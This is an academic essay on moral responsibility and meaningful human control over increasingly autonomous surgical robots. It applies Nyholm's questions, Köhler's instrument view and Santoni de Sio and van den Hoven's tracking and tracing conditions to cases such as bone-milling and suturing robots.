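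He then turns to two car crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on the arrangement. If the person in the car supervises it and would take over when necessary, she is responsible. If the makers monitor the car and keep updating it so that it drives as they think it should, they are mainly responsible. Many cases are mixed. For example, a private owner may choose the destination while the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm does not try to settle how the two should divide responsibility.

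The comparison with the robbery is weaker than it looks because the adult intends the robbery, which makes blame easy to justify, whereas a surgeon does not intend the robot to injure anyone. Nyholm's description of the supervised car also assumes that the human *would* take over if needed, which is doubtful in many accidents. A supervisor who has half a second to react, or no sign that anything is wrong, has very little control. Nyholm discusses Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that we cannot fairly expect users to pay enough attention to prevent them. A surgeon watching a very reliable robot may be in the same position.

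Nyholm accepts that a responsibility gap could arise if people completely lost control of a robot, or if a military robot spontaneously appeared on a battlefield. But people design, buy and switch on a hospital's robots, so there are always people whose conduct we can examine, although they may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

### Five questions for a surgical robot

Nyholm proposes five questions for finding the people most responsible. He wrote them for cars and military robots, but they transfer easily to a bone-milling robot. The answers below are for a case in which the leg shifts, the software doesn't detect it, and the robot cuts in the wrong place. They are inferences from how such a robot works.

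| Nyholm's question, adapted | Answer for the bone-milling robot |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the robot while it runs? | The surgeon |
| Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it? | The surgeon, although taking over also requires the skill to finish by hand |
| Whose preferences does it follow in the way it works? | The surgeon's, for the plan she approved; the manufacturer's, for how the software detects and responds to movement |
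| Who is best placed to observe what it does? | The surgeon and her team, for this patient; the manufacturer, for patterns across many hospitals, if it collects the data |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | The surgeon in outline; the manufacturer's engineers in detail |

The surgeon appears in every row, but she is not necessarily the person most to blame. If the leg moved two millimetres under a surgical drape, she could have stopped the robot but had no reason to. In that case, the manufacturer's choices about detecting movement and the work of whoever secured the leg matter much more. If the leg slipped visibly and she let the robot continue, her responsibility is hard to deny.

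Nyholm's questions are good for identifying candidates for responsibility, but not for weighing the answers when there are several candidates. They also leave out the hospital, which chose the robot and decided how much training its surgeons would get. Nyholm addresses this separately by adding that owners' rights and people's roles matter too.

### Partner, instrument or mediator

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that robots act under supervision but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Philosophers who study joint action agree that doing something together requires a shared intention. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side, for example, are not going for a walk together, because they have no such intention. These philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is, and Köhler looks for a theory that a robot could satisfy.

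Margaret Gilbert's theory requires the partners to take on obligations to each other, which a robot cannot do. John Searle treats the intention behind "we are going for a walk" as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes machines. Michael Bratman's theory is more promising for Nyholm. Roughly, it requires three things of two partners:

- Each intends that they do the thing together.
- Each intends to do it because of both their intentions, and through individual plans that are compatible.
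- All of this is common knowledge between them.

A bone-milling robot can do its job well without meeting these conditions. The surgeon intends to use the robot to prepare the bone, and the robot works towards a cavity of a certain shape, but neither has to intend that "we" prepare the bone. This is still a problem if the surgeon is in charge, because the version of Bratman's theory for groups with a chain of command also requires a shared intention.

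Köhler's own view is that people simply use robots as instruments. An instrument in this sense can perceive and act, as a police dog does. Whoever trains and sells the dog must make sure that it is good at its job and that its handler can control it and knows the risks. The handler must keep it away from innocent bystanders and not use it where the danger is too great. Köhler thinks that designers and users of robots have similar duties, which should be stricter because people have more control over a robot than over a dog.

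Köhler compares using a dog to achieve a goal with using a machine that behaves randomly, where each carries a five per cent chance of harming a bystander. Köhler sees no difference between them that matters for responsibility. If that is right, functional autonomy matters morally here only through its effects on things like risk and control. The comparison assumes that we know the risks and that they are equal, but with a new surgical robot, nobody may know whether the risk is five per cent or one.

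In practice, Nyholm and Köhler differ mostly in emphasis. Köhler points out that Nyholm's five questions are the same ones we would ask after an accident with an instrument. Nyholm's examples focus on supervision while the robot is running, and Köhler's on earlier decisions about testing, training and whether to use the robot at all. Köhler better explains why we should examine those earlier decisions, since the people who made them had time to think, whereas a supervisor may have had almost none.

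Haltaufderheide and colleagues found a related division in the literature on surgery. Some authors see the robot as a tool that carries out the surgeon's intentions, so they regard her as fully in control and think robotic surgery raises few new ethical questions. Others see it as a mediator between surgeon and patient that changes what she can perceive and do, for instance by limiting the path of an instrument. Haltaufderheide and colleagues consider the two views complementary, but they expect the tool view to become inadequate as robots grow more active. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks of a robot as an elaborate scalpel, but it does not apply to Köhler, who counts even dogs as instruments. *A review on legal issues of medical robots* (2024) also favours treating present robots as tools, for the practical reason that they assist more than they act on their own.

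Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take the mediator view much further. They use sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between intermediaries, whose input determines their output, and mediators, which transform what passes through them. Their example is Noah, a fictional boy whose careful hand-washing during the COVID-19 pandemic has become a compulsion. His family can join a trial of a "smart wristband" that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. The therapists don't fully understand the sensor processing, comparative data for children are scarce, and Noah's parents disagree about whether to take part. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility belongs to no single person or device and arises within the whole network.

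Kropp and Renner are right that many people and things shape the result, but that doesn't mean we can't separate their contributions. If the wristband misreads children because its makers calibrated it on adults, we can ask whether the makers warned anyone and whether the researchers checked. Kropp and Renner's own claim that particular actors, none of them an AI, authorise the introduction of AI is a reason to ask such questions. A description of the network is most useful for finding people an investigation might otherwise miss, such as the technician who set an alarm threshold.

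### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues dispute the idea that human oversight decreases as a robot becomes more autonomous, which they take Yang and colleagues' levels of autonomy to imply. They argue that people still have a great deal to do around even the most autonomous surgical robots in use. The surgeon selects a strategy from those the robot generates. She and her team position the patient correctly relative to the machine, enter the patient's details, upload images and attach sensors. A mistake in any of these tasks can make the robot injure the patient, even if the robot works perfectly.

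This shows that people remain necessary, but not that they keep control of the robot's choices. Positioning a leg correctly before the operation does not let anyone correct a cut halfway through it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues seem to accept this difference, because they write elsewhere in the same article that "the more autonomous a system is, the less human control exists". Their argument is best understood as being about where to look for human mistakes. As the robot does more of the cutting, more of the surgeon's responsibility concerns preparation, the choice of strategy and supervision.

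They also describe a case in which the surgeon harms the patient by moving an instrument along a path the robot chose. She has physical control over the instrument but may lack knowledge, if she had no way to tell that the path was bad. When a robot stalls and she has to finish by hand, she controls every movement, but the time already lost may have left her with much less control over the patient's outcome.

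Control over the means and control over the result can also change in opposite directions. The more autonomous bone mill, which plans a new path when the leg moves, gives the surgeon less control over the cutter's route but more control over where the cavity ends up, which is what she and the patient care about. Similarly, the signals from Noah's wristband are supposed to help him regain control over his own behaviour, but Kropp and Renner warn that a device that takes too much control might make him dependent on it.

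The four-step argument still holds because it requires only that autonomy *changes* control. But we can't infer the surgeon's share of the blame from the robot's level of autonomy alone. We would also have to know which choices the robot took over, whether the surgeon could notice a bad one, and whether she could still prevent the harm. Theories of meaningful human control, with their tracking and tracing conditions, are attempts to state such requirements precisely.

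### Harm that nobody foresaw

The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when harm is unforeseen, and Köhler distinguishes two kinds of unforeseen harm. In one, nobody can predict what the machine will do. Such unpredictability may be harmless, as with a chess program whose moves no human can anticipate. But if the machine is an armed robot, Köhler argues, as Nyholm did about randomising equipment, that whoever recklessly chose to use it is responsible for the result. A hospital that let an unpredictable robot operate on patients would be reckless in the same way.

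In the other kind, which is more typical of medicine, the robot is reliable and its makers have tested it thoroughly, but nobody can rule out a rare failure. Köhler points out that the same is true of every instrument that carries a risk. Users who knowingly take the risk often bear responsibility for the harm, depending on how likely and how serious it was. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident and denies that it creates a responsibility gap.

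This answer partly depends on what "responsibility gap" means. If it means any harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, it covers blameless accidents with robots, but also fatal allergic reactions that no test could have predicted, which have always happened in hospitals. Köhler uses the term more narrowly, for cases where someone also *ought* to be responsible. The stitch through the ureter seems closer to this narrower kind of gap, because a careless human surgeon would have been to blame for it. But the surgeon would have been to blame because he was careless, and a robot cannot be careless in the relevant sense. If the robot's developers, owner and supervisor all took proper care, the similarity between its stitch and the surgeon's is not enough to show that one of these people ought to bear the blame.

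In his 2013 work on medical robots, Edoardo Datteri focuses on the decision to use a robot. He thinks that existing concepts and laws can handle most injuries from malfunctions, and he is more concerned about harm from a robot that works normally. His example is the Lokomat, a motorised frame that moves the legs of patients who are learning to walk again, for instance after a stroke. Researchers found that walking in the frame changed people's muscle activation patterns, partly because it restricted pelvic movement. This change may be harmless, and having fewer movements to manage may even help early in therapy, but nobody knows this for certain without a good theory of how the nervous system recovers.

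The therapist in this example can see the robot, adjust it and stop it at any time. But she doesn't know its long-term effects, and being able to stop the robot doesn't make up for that. She and the people who program the therapy have a duty to find out what they reasonably can before treating patients and to keep checking afterwards. If a patient walks worse years later, it would be unfair to blame her for an effect no one could have anticipated, but fair if the published research contained warning signs and she had never looked.

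### Responsibility without control

Nyholm says that many responsibilities do not depend on direct control, because some come from a person's role and others from ownership. A head surgeon may have to explain to a family what went wrong in an operation that a colleague performed, and a hospital that owns a robot has to maintain it. These are real responsibilities, so they count against the broad claim that responsibility depends on control.

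They are less of a problem for the narrower claim about blame. Roles and ownership usually come with some control, such as the power to cancel an operation, insist on training or take a machine out of service, and people can be at fault for how they use that power. Ownership can also come without control. An investor who owned a robot through a leasing company, for example, might have no say in its maintenance or use. It might be reasonable to make the investor contribute to an injured patient's compensation, but blaming the investor for the injury would be odd.

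According to Haltaufderheide and colleagues, Datteri argues that after an injury we need to identify someone to blame and someone, possibly another party, to compensate the patient. The law can provide compensation without blame through strict liability. *Management of Medico-Legal Risks in Digital Health Era* explains that the patient then has to prove the damage but not that anyone breached a duty. Haltaufderheide and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to share such costs fairly among hospitals, manufacturers and individuals. Datteri's demand for someone to blame is too strong if it applies to every injury, because sometimes nobody did anything wrong.

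Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that all users of automated cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. A similar scheme could work for surgery, with hospitals paying a charge for each robotic operation. Suppose two surgeons use the same robot with equal care, and by chance it injures one surgeon's patient. Both took the same risk, so it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky one responsible. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but nobody deserves it. Insurance would not satisfy that wish, but if nobody deserves punishment, the wish is not a good reason to punish the surgeon.

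A doctor might also accept responsibility voluntarily. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, Wiliński and Ranisch argue that doctors can, and perhaps should, take responsibility for outcomes that AI causes even when they are not morally responsible in the traditional sense. They see this as an extension of the obligations that doctors already have to their patients. To keep it from becoming arbitrary, the doctor must have the relevant expertise, and the responsibility must fit her professional role, including the limits that law and ethics set on the duties of her specialty.

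This is partly right, because a patient who wakes up with an injury needs a person to explain what happened, arrange further treatment and make sure that someone investigates. It is not enough for the surgeon who recommended the operation to say that the robot did it, even if that is true. She can take on these tasks without having controlled the robot's every movement, just as a parent can apologise and pay for a window that a child has broken.

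But her willingness to answer for the harm cannot make her guilty of it. If she accepts responsibility for a software fault that she could not have detected, she makes a promise to the patient but does not change who caused the fault. Wiliński and Ranisch recognise that doctors could become scapegoats for what AI does, but their conditions may not prevent it. A surgeon can be an expert in hip replacement and still know very little about how a robot's software detects movement. And if doctors *should* accept this responsibility, a surgeon who refuses it will look unprofessional, so the choice is less voluntary than it sounds. A manufacturer would also have an incentive to encourage her to accept.

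## When a surgeon's control over a robot is meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered public debate through discussions of weapons. In November 2013, diplomats met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select their own targets. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works against unnecessary harm from weapons, wrote a briefing paper for the meeting, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). The organisation expected no state to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back to anyone. But it added that involving a person is not enough, because that person might press a "fire button" every time a light came on, with no other information.

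The person at the button has some control, since nothing fires unless she presses it, but she has no way to tell a good shot from a bad one. If a spring pressed the button whenever the light came on, the weapon would hit the same targets. In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) describes such a person as acting "without cognitive clarity or awareness" and denies that she has human control in a substantive sense. A surgeon who clicks "approve" on every plan a robot displays, without being able to read the plans, is in the same position.

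Article 36 did not conclude that a person must choose every target. It discussed existing shells that search an area for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The commander picks the area but not the vehicle. If the area is small and the search is short, she can know what else is there, such as a school bus whose engine might also match. Similarly, a bone mill that can cut only inside the planned cavity, on a leg clamped in place, leaves the surgeon far less to watch for than one that can reach the whole knee.

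### Guidance control

The word "meaningful" gives an engineer very little guidance on what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply a theory of what makes control meaningful. They start from the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which Battaglia used to argue that robots cannot take over responsibility.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it, which depends on the mental process that led to the action. The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise strong reasons for or against the action and act accordingly. It must also be her own, which roughly means that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame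 her for those effects.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. His decisions do not respond to a reason that he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but through a process that somebody else implanted. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin lacks these excuses and is responsible for the result, because she chose the procedure knowing that it was random.

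Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, even causes that fully determine them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need such a theory because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine would automatically remove responsibility for it. They treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. When a surgeon and a robot together determine where a stitch goes, we can apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions about a single mind to the pair. This gives two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard as necessary for meaningful human control.

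### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off the television and correctly concludes that Federer has won. But it had started to rain, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer had good grounds for her true belief, but she didn't know that Federer had won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

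For a suturing robot that has to keep its needle out of the ureter, the corresponding requirements are:

- If the ureter were in the needle's path, the robot would stop or choose another path.
- If the ureter were not in the path, the robot would not stop on its account.

A good record does not guarantee that a robot meets the first requirement, because the robot may have treated only patients whose ureters lay well out of the way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies in its pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. A suturing robot might likewise learn to avoid the side of the camera image where the ureter usually is. No real system would meet the requirements every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, which will depend on the purpose.

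On this account, the robot must both detect the ureter and act on the reason people have for caring about it. If the surgeon must cut through the ureter to remove a tumour, a robot that always refuses has detected the ureter correctly but responded badly.

A system may be under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even when the operator wants something else. Changing the conditions in which a machine works can improve tracking without making the machine more capable. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, clamping the patient's leg leaves a bone mill with fewer movements to detect.

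### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person to everyone who designs or uses a system. Their tracing condition requires at least one person among them who

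1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. In a hospital, the engineers might know that blood on the lens blocks a robot's camera and assume that the surgeon will notice. The surgeon might accept responsibility for her patient but wrongly believe that the robot stops by itself when its camera is blocked.

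Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that there is arguably a responsibility gap in the military version, but that conclusion doesn't follow, at least for the hospital. A failure of tracing shows that the arrangement is bad, but people involved in it can still be to blame. Engineers who knew about the camera and never warned anyone have done something wrong, and so has a hospital that put an untrained surgeon in charge.

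Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss airline pilots, whose situation is closer to a surgeon's. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from collisions. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, though he can override it. Before flying, he should check that the cockpit allows him to do what he ought to do. If he neglects the check and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because of that neglect. But he cannot inspect every component, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and some of the responsibility may be theirs. Designers therefore have a duty to make the pilot's check reasonably easy. Likewise, a surgeon should find out before an operation whether the stop command halts the needle at once or lets the robot finish its stitch, and the manufacturer should make that information easy to find.

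### Motives and good reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the word "reasons", which is central to the tracking condition, has two meanings. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief combined with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one.

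In surgery the difference can be serious. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the small duct that connects it to the common bile duct. Suppose she mistakes the common bile duct, which must stay intact, for the small one. Her motivating reason for cutting is her belief that this is the small duct, but the fact that it is the common bile duct is a normative reason not to cut. A robot that tracks her motivating reason will help her cut the wrong duct.

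According to Veluwenkamp, later writers on meaningful human control have mostly taken "reasons" to mean intentions, plans and other states of mind. He thinks this is a mistake, because the theory gets its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires normative reasons. A drug addict, for example, acts on her motives, since she wants the drug and believes it will make her high, but she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

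A deliberate crime seems to count against Veluwenkamp's reading. If a surgeon uses a robot to injure a patient on purpose, the robot does not respond to the very strong reason against doing so, yet the surgeon plainly has the kind of control that justifies blaming her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. They hold that the tracking condition is satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's own, wrong reasons. At least here, they seem to mean motives when they speak of reasons. Veluwenkamp could reply that responsiveness is a capacity. The surgeon could have recognised the reason against injuring the patient, and if she had acted on it, the robot would have done something else. This seems right, but it means we have to look at the person's capacities as well as what the robot did.

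Veluwenkamp's other argument relies on the distinction between *agent-neutral* reasons, which apply to everyone in the same way, and *agent-relative* reasons, which depend on who the person is. Everyone has an agent-neutral reason to visit an old woman if a visit would make her happy, but only her children have the agent-relative reason that she is their mother. Classical utilitarians, who think we should always do what produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, no set of normative reasons belongs to the surgeon and not to the manufacturer. We then cannot work out who is responsible for a robot from which reasons it tracks, although some defenders of the theory use tracking for this purpose.

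He sees three ways out:

- Deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many versions of a popular moral theory.
- Let tracking concern motives, which always belong to someone, and find another justification for the theory.
- Keep tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves, and leave it to tracing to determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last, and surgical cases support his view. The surgeon, her assistant and the robot's engineers all have the same reason not to cut the common bile duct, but they differ in what each could have known and done about it.

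Kozlovski (2025) comes closest to a reply in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. He defends using "reasons" loosely to cover goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, because designers in different fields need to take account of different things. A self-driving car, for instance, should respond to its passenger's choice of destination but not to a wish to cause a traffic jam. This flexibility is convenient, but it does not meet the objection, because the surgeon's intention to cut and the fact about the duct would both count as reasons, and the designer would still have to decide which the robot should follow.

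Kozlovski raises the further problem that reasons may not favour any single action, even after someone has weighed them all. For example, one row of stitches might be less likely to leak and another less likely to narrow the bowel, with neither better overall for the patient. A robot could respond to every relevant reason and still have to pick one. The surgeon or the patient might want to make that choice, although neither could say the robot had chosen wrongly.

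### The surgeon's duties from level 0 to level 3

Yang and colleagues wanted the treating physician to stay in control "to a significant extent", but did not explain what this involves. In *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution*, Siciliano and Tamburrini (2019) explain it by the two purposes control should serve. It should let people prevent or reduce harm from the robot. If harm occurs anyway, it should leave no responsibility gap, so that people can distribute moral and legal responsibility among those involved. An arrangement may serve only one of these purposes. For example, a flight recorder in a surgical robot would help to establish who did what after a bad cut, but it would not prevent the cut.

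In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to surgery one level of autonomy at a time. In their view, a surgeon who approves the robot's actions without scrutiny does not have meaningful control. She needs enough time and information to make an informed judgement, and the ability to act on it. They stop at level 3 because they consider the ethics of the higher levels speculative.

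Their main claim is that the effort a surgeon needs to supervise a robot depends not just on the level but also on the robot's task, where in the body it performs it, and the technique it uses. The table summarizes their account.

| Level | The surgeon's duty | What makes the duty harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct every movement and check that the instruments do what she intends | Movements finer than an unaided hand can make |
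| 1 | Override the robot's corrections when they are wrong | Boundaries that software has generated or learned |
| 2 | Watch the robot perform its task and intervene promptly | Soft tissue that moves and changes shape |
| 3 | Understand, compare and approve strategies in time | Complex strategies, or learned ones that are hard to interpret |

Ficuciello and colleagues think that the design of a level 0 robot guarantees meaningful control. The robot changes the surgeon's movements only to bring them closer to what she intended, and she has time to see whether it has succeeded. This is a fair description of a working robot, but if the arm malfunctions, the surgeon has as good an excuse as she would at any other level.

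A level 1 robot may oppose something the surgeon consciously intends. If a virtual fixture stops her instrument at a boundary, she must be able to overrule it, and she needs enough time and information to decide whether she should. A surgeon who drew the boundary herself knows where it should be, but if software learned to draw it from other surgeons' operations, its position is statistically uncertain, and Ficuciello and colleagues think the surgeon has to check it more often.

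The override has a drawback they do not discuss. A surgeon who mistakes the common bile duct for the smaller one can also overrule a fixture that has correctly marked it as forbidden. Removing the override would be worse, because the fixture will sometimes be wrong and she would then have no way to overrule it. A sensible compromise would be to require a deliberate step before overriding, for instance by showing her what the software has detected and asking her to confirm.

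### Bone and bowel

Ficuciello and colleagues compare two robots at level 2. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip, following a plan made from scans taken before the operation. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research machine, has sewn pig intestine better than expert surgeons on several measures.

Bone is rigid, so a team can measure it beforehand and fix it in place, and software can predict fairly well where everything will be a minute later. The surgeon mainly has to notice whether the bone has shifted and whether the cutter is following the plan.

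Intestine moves with breathing and blood flow, and it stretches when a needle pulls on it. STAR tracks this movement by following fluorescent markers in the tissue with a near-infrared camera. Its software fits a line of stitches through the markers and adjusts the line as they move, while a force sensor limits the tension on the thread. The surgeon can correct the positions, so she has to judge both whether the tissue has changed and whether the robot has adapted correctly. If a marker slipped, the robot could follow it accurately and still put the stitch in the wrong place. The marker is only a proxy for the tissue, much as engine heat is a proxy for an enemy vehicle in Article 36's example.

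Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that someone supervising a robot like STAR has to look more often and think harder than someone supervising a robot like ROBODOC. They infer this from the kind of tissue each robot works on and do not measure any supervisors. A robot like STAR plausibly does need checking more often, but a robot like ROBODOC may be no easier to check well, since a supervisor's attention could wander during a long, uneventful cut through bone.

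The comparison also shows that a single level can obscure differences between a robot's tasks. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, another bone-milling robot, at level 3 for its planning, while Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC at level 2 for its milling. They put STAR at level 2 for its sewing and, to a limited extent, at level 3 for planning the line of stitches. A surgeon who uses such a machine has the duties of both levels in the same operation.

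Few surgeons can sew a vessel a millimetre wide, so a robot that could do it might make microsurgery available to many more patients. But if only an expert can recognise and correct the robot's mistakes, the less experienced surgeons it was meant to help cannot supervise it properly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could solve this. Training might teach a surgeon to recognise a bad stitch even if she could not sew a good one herself, but she would still need a colleague who could repair it.

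### Approving a strategy

At level 3, the surgeon has to decide competently whether to accept a strategy the robot has generated. For Ficuciello and colleagues, this means she understands the rationale for the robot's proposals, can compare their merits and can decide in time. They suggest that robots may eventually need software that explains the proposals, especially if the robots have learned them from data. Today the data come from strategies human surgeons devised. If robots later learn from other robots' strategies and their results, a surgeon may have to approve a plan unlike anything she has seen.

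Requiring the surgeon to understand every step of the computation would be too demanding. She can often check the plan itself, for example whether the implant fits and whether the path avoids the large vessels. But some faults will not be visible in the plan, and an explanation that takes ten minutes to read is of little use while the patient's abdomen is open. Ficuciello and colleagues leave it to the people who build and use these robots to decide how much explanation is enough.

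According to Cho (2026), an interface should enable a surgeon to monitor the robot, verify what it does and intervene. The surgeon needs all three. A live image lets her monitor the robot, but she cannot verify a boundary if the image does not show what lies behind the tissue, and a stop button is little help if she cannot tell when to press it.

The surgeon also needs the authority to control the robot. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) lists four properties that other researchers have proposed for human-robot teams, one of which is that the relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the robot. In an operating theatre, someone can have the ability without the authority. A trainee beside the patient may see a bad stitch and be able to reach the button, while the hospital allows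 only the consultant to press it. If the consultant is away on the telephone, nobody in the theatre has both the ability and the authority to intervene.

These duties also help settle who is responsible after harm occurs. Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon may be responsible for harm caused by a robot acting on its own if she neglected her supervision and more care might have prevented the harm. If she can show that she fulfilled her duties, she can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to anyone else who was at fault.

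### Four seconds to object

Suppose a robot is joining two ends of bowel with 20 stitches. (All the figures here are invented.) It displays each planned stitch for four seconds and then sews it unless the surgeon objects. She needs six seconds to check a stitch properly, because she has to judge its distance from the edge, the thickness of the tissue and whether the needle might catch the opposite wall. The robot places the twelfth stitch too close to the edge. The stitch tears out, and three days later the bowel leaks into the patient's abdomen. Who is responsible for the leak?

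The surgeon was watching the screen and had a working button, so she could monitor the robot and intervene. But she could not verify the stitch, because she had completed only two thirds of her check when the needle went in. By Ficuciello and colleagues' standard, she did not have meaningful control over that stitch, and it would be unfair to blame her simply for not spotting the mistake. Her four-second silence was not informed approval, however the robot logged it.

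A critic might answer that she should have objected to every stitch she had not finished checking. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the button does. If it holds the plan on the screen, she could easily have gotten her six seconds by pressing it, and should have. If it cancels the plan and leaves her to sew the stitch by hand, objecting every time would amount to not using the robot. How bad the stitch looked also matters. A full check takes six seconds, but if the needle was pointing at the wrong loop of bowel, she could have seen that in one second.

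Then there is the question of who chose four seconds. A window of eight seconds would give her time to check, and it would add only 80 seconds to the whole row of stitches. For a planned operation on a stable patient, it is hard to think of a good reason not to wait. Responsibility for the short window could lie in several places:

- The manufacturer fixed it at four seconds, although its own tests had shown that surgeons needed six. The manufacturer is then mainly responsible.
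- The manufacturer set it at ten seconds, and the hospital shortened it to fit more operations into the day. The hospital's managers are then mainly responsible.
- The surgeon could have changed the setting, and knew from earlier operations that she could not keep up. Her responsibility then traces back to her decision to carry on, as the pilot's traces back to the check he neglected.

More than one of these people may be at fault. For instance, if the manufacturer fixed the window and the surgeon knew it was too short, she should have reported the problem or refused to use the robot, and the manufacturer should not have sold it in that state.

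All this assumes that the twelfth stitch caused the leak. A join in the bowel can leak even when every stitch is good, for example because the tissue has a poor blood supply. In that case the four-second window would still be a fault, but it would not make anyone responsible for this leak. Investigators would also want to know whether the surgeon would have caught the mistake given six seconds. A record of what the screen showed, and for how long, would help them more than the fact that she did not object.

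In a different version of the example, the robot places its stitches very well and adjusts them for the thickness of the tissue, and its engineers understand its limits and accept responsibility for it. Both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions might then hold, even though the surgeon cannot properly check any of the stitches. The humans in control need not be the ones in the room, so this is not much of a defect in the theory. The engineers may have meaningful control over how the robot sews, but it would be wrong to tell the patient that her surgeon approved each stitch.

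### When waiting harms the patient

An eighty-second delay may matter a great deal when an artery in the brain has burst, though it matters little in a planned bowel operation. Ficuciello and colleagues consider two ways of saving time in such emergencies. The robot could start on its own strategy unless the surgeon vetoed it within a short time, as in the suturing example, but with a better justification. More drastically, the robot could choose and carry out a strategy without waiting for the surgeon.

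For the drastic version, they suggest severe spontaneous bleeding, as from an aneurysm (a weak, bulging part of an artery). A robot working inside the blood vessels might stabilise the patient sooner than a surgeon could. They call this *restricted unconditional autonomy* and place it between levels 3 and 4, because the robot would plan and perform a limited task rather than a whole operation. No robot had reached this level when they wrote.

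The argument for the exception is that control is supposed to protect the patient. Requiring approval defeats that purpose if the delay would harm patients more than the mistakes a surgeon would catch during it. Evidence that the robot is faster is relevant only to the harm from delay. A hospital would also need to know how often the robot chooses badly and how often a hurried surgeon would notice.

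A robot might act on a false alarm, such as a harmless shadow on a scan that it misreads as bleeding, and start a dangerous procedure on someone who does not need it. The need for speed is a reason to let the robot begin without permission, but a surgeon who can see that it has entered the wrong vessel should still be able to stop it, unless stopping halfway would be even more dangerous.

Ficuciello and colleagues present the exception as a case where we may have to give up meaningful human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, people might keep that control in another form. Somebody has to decide in advance which emergencies the robot may treat, which vessels it may enter and for how long. The people who decide can have time, information and a clear understanding that they will answer for the result. The surgeon gives up control over the moment of action, as a pilot does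 when he defers to the collision system. If the robot then harms a patient, we should look mainly at how well people made those advance decisions.

Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024), in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, return to microsurgery and emergency surgery as the fields that may push autonomy beyond its present state. They point to possible tensions in both between preserving human control and doing what is best for the patient. The difficulty differs between the two fields. A surgeon who lacks the skill to supervise a robot working on tiny vessels may acquire it through training, or ask an expert to watch with her. In a sudden haemorrhage, even an expert may have too little time to supervise, so of the two, only emergency surgery gives a reason to let the robot proceed unsupervised.

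### Keeping a surgeon in the loop

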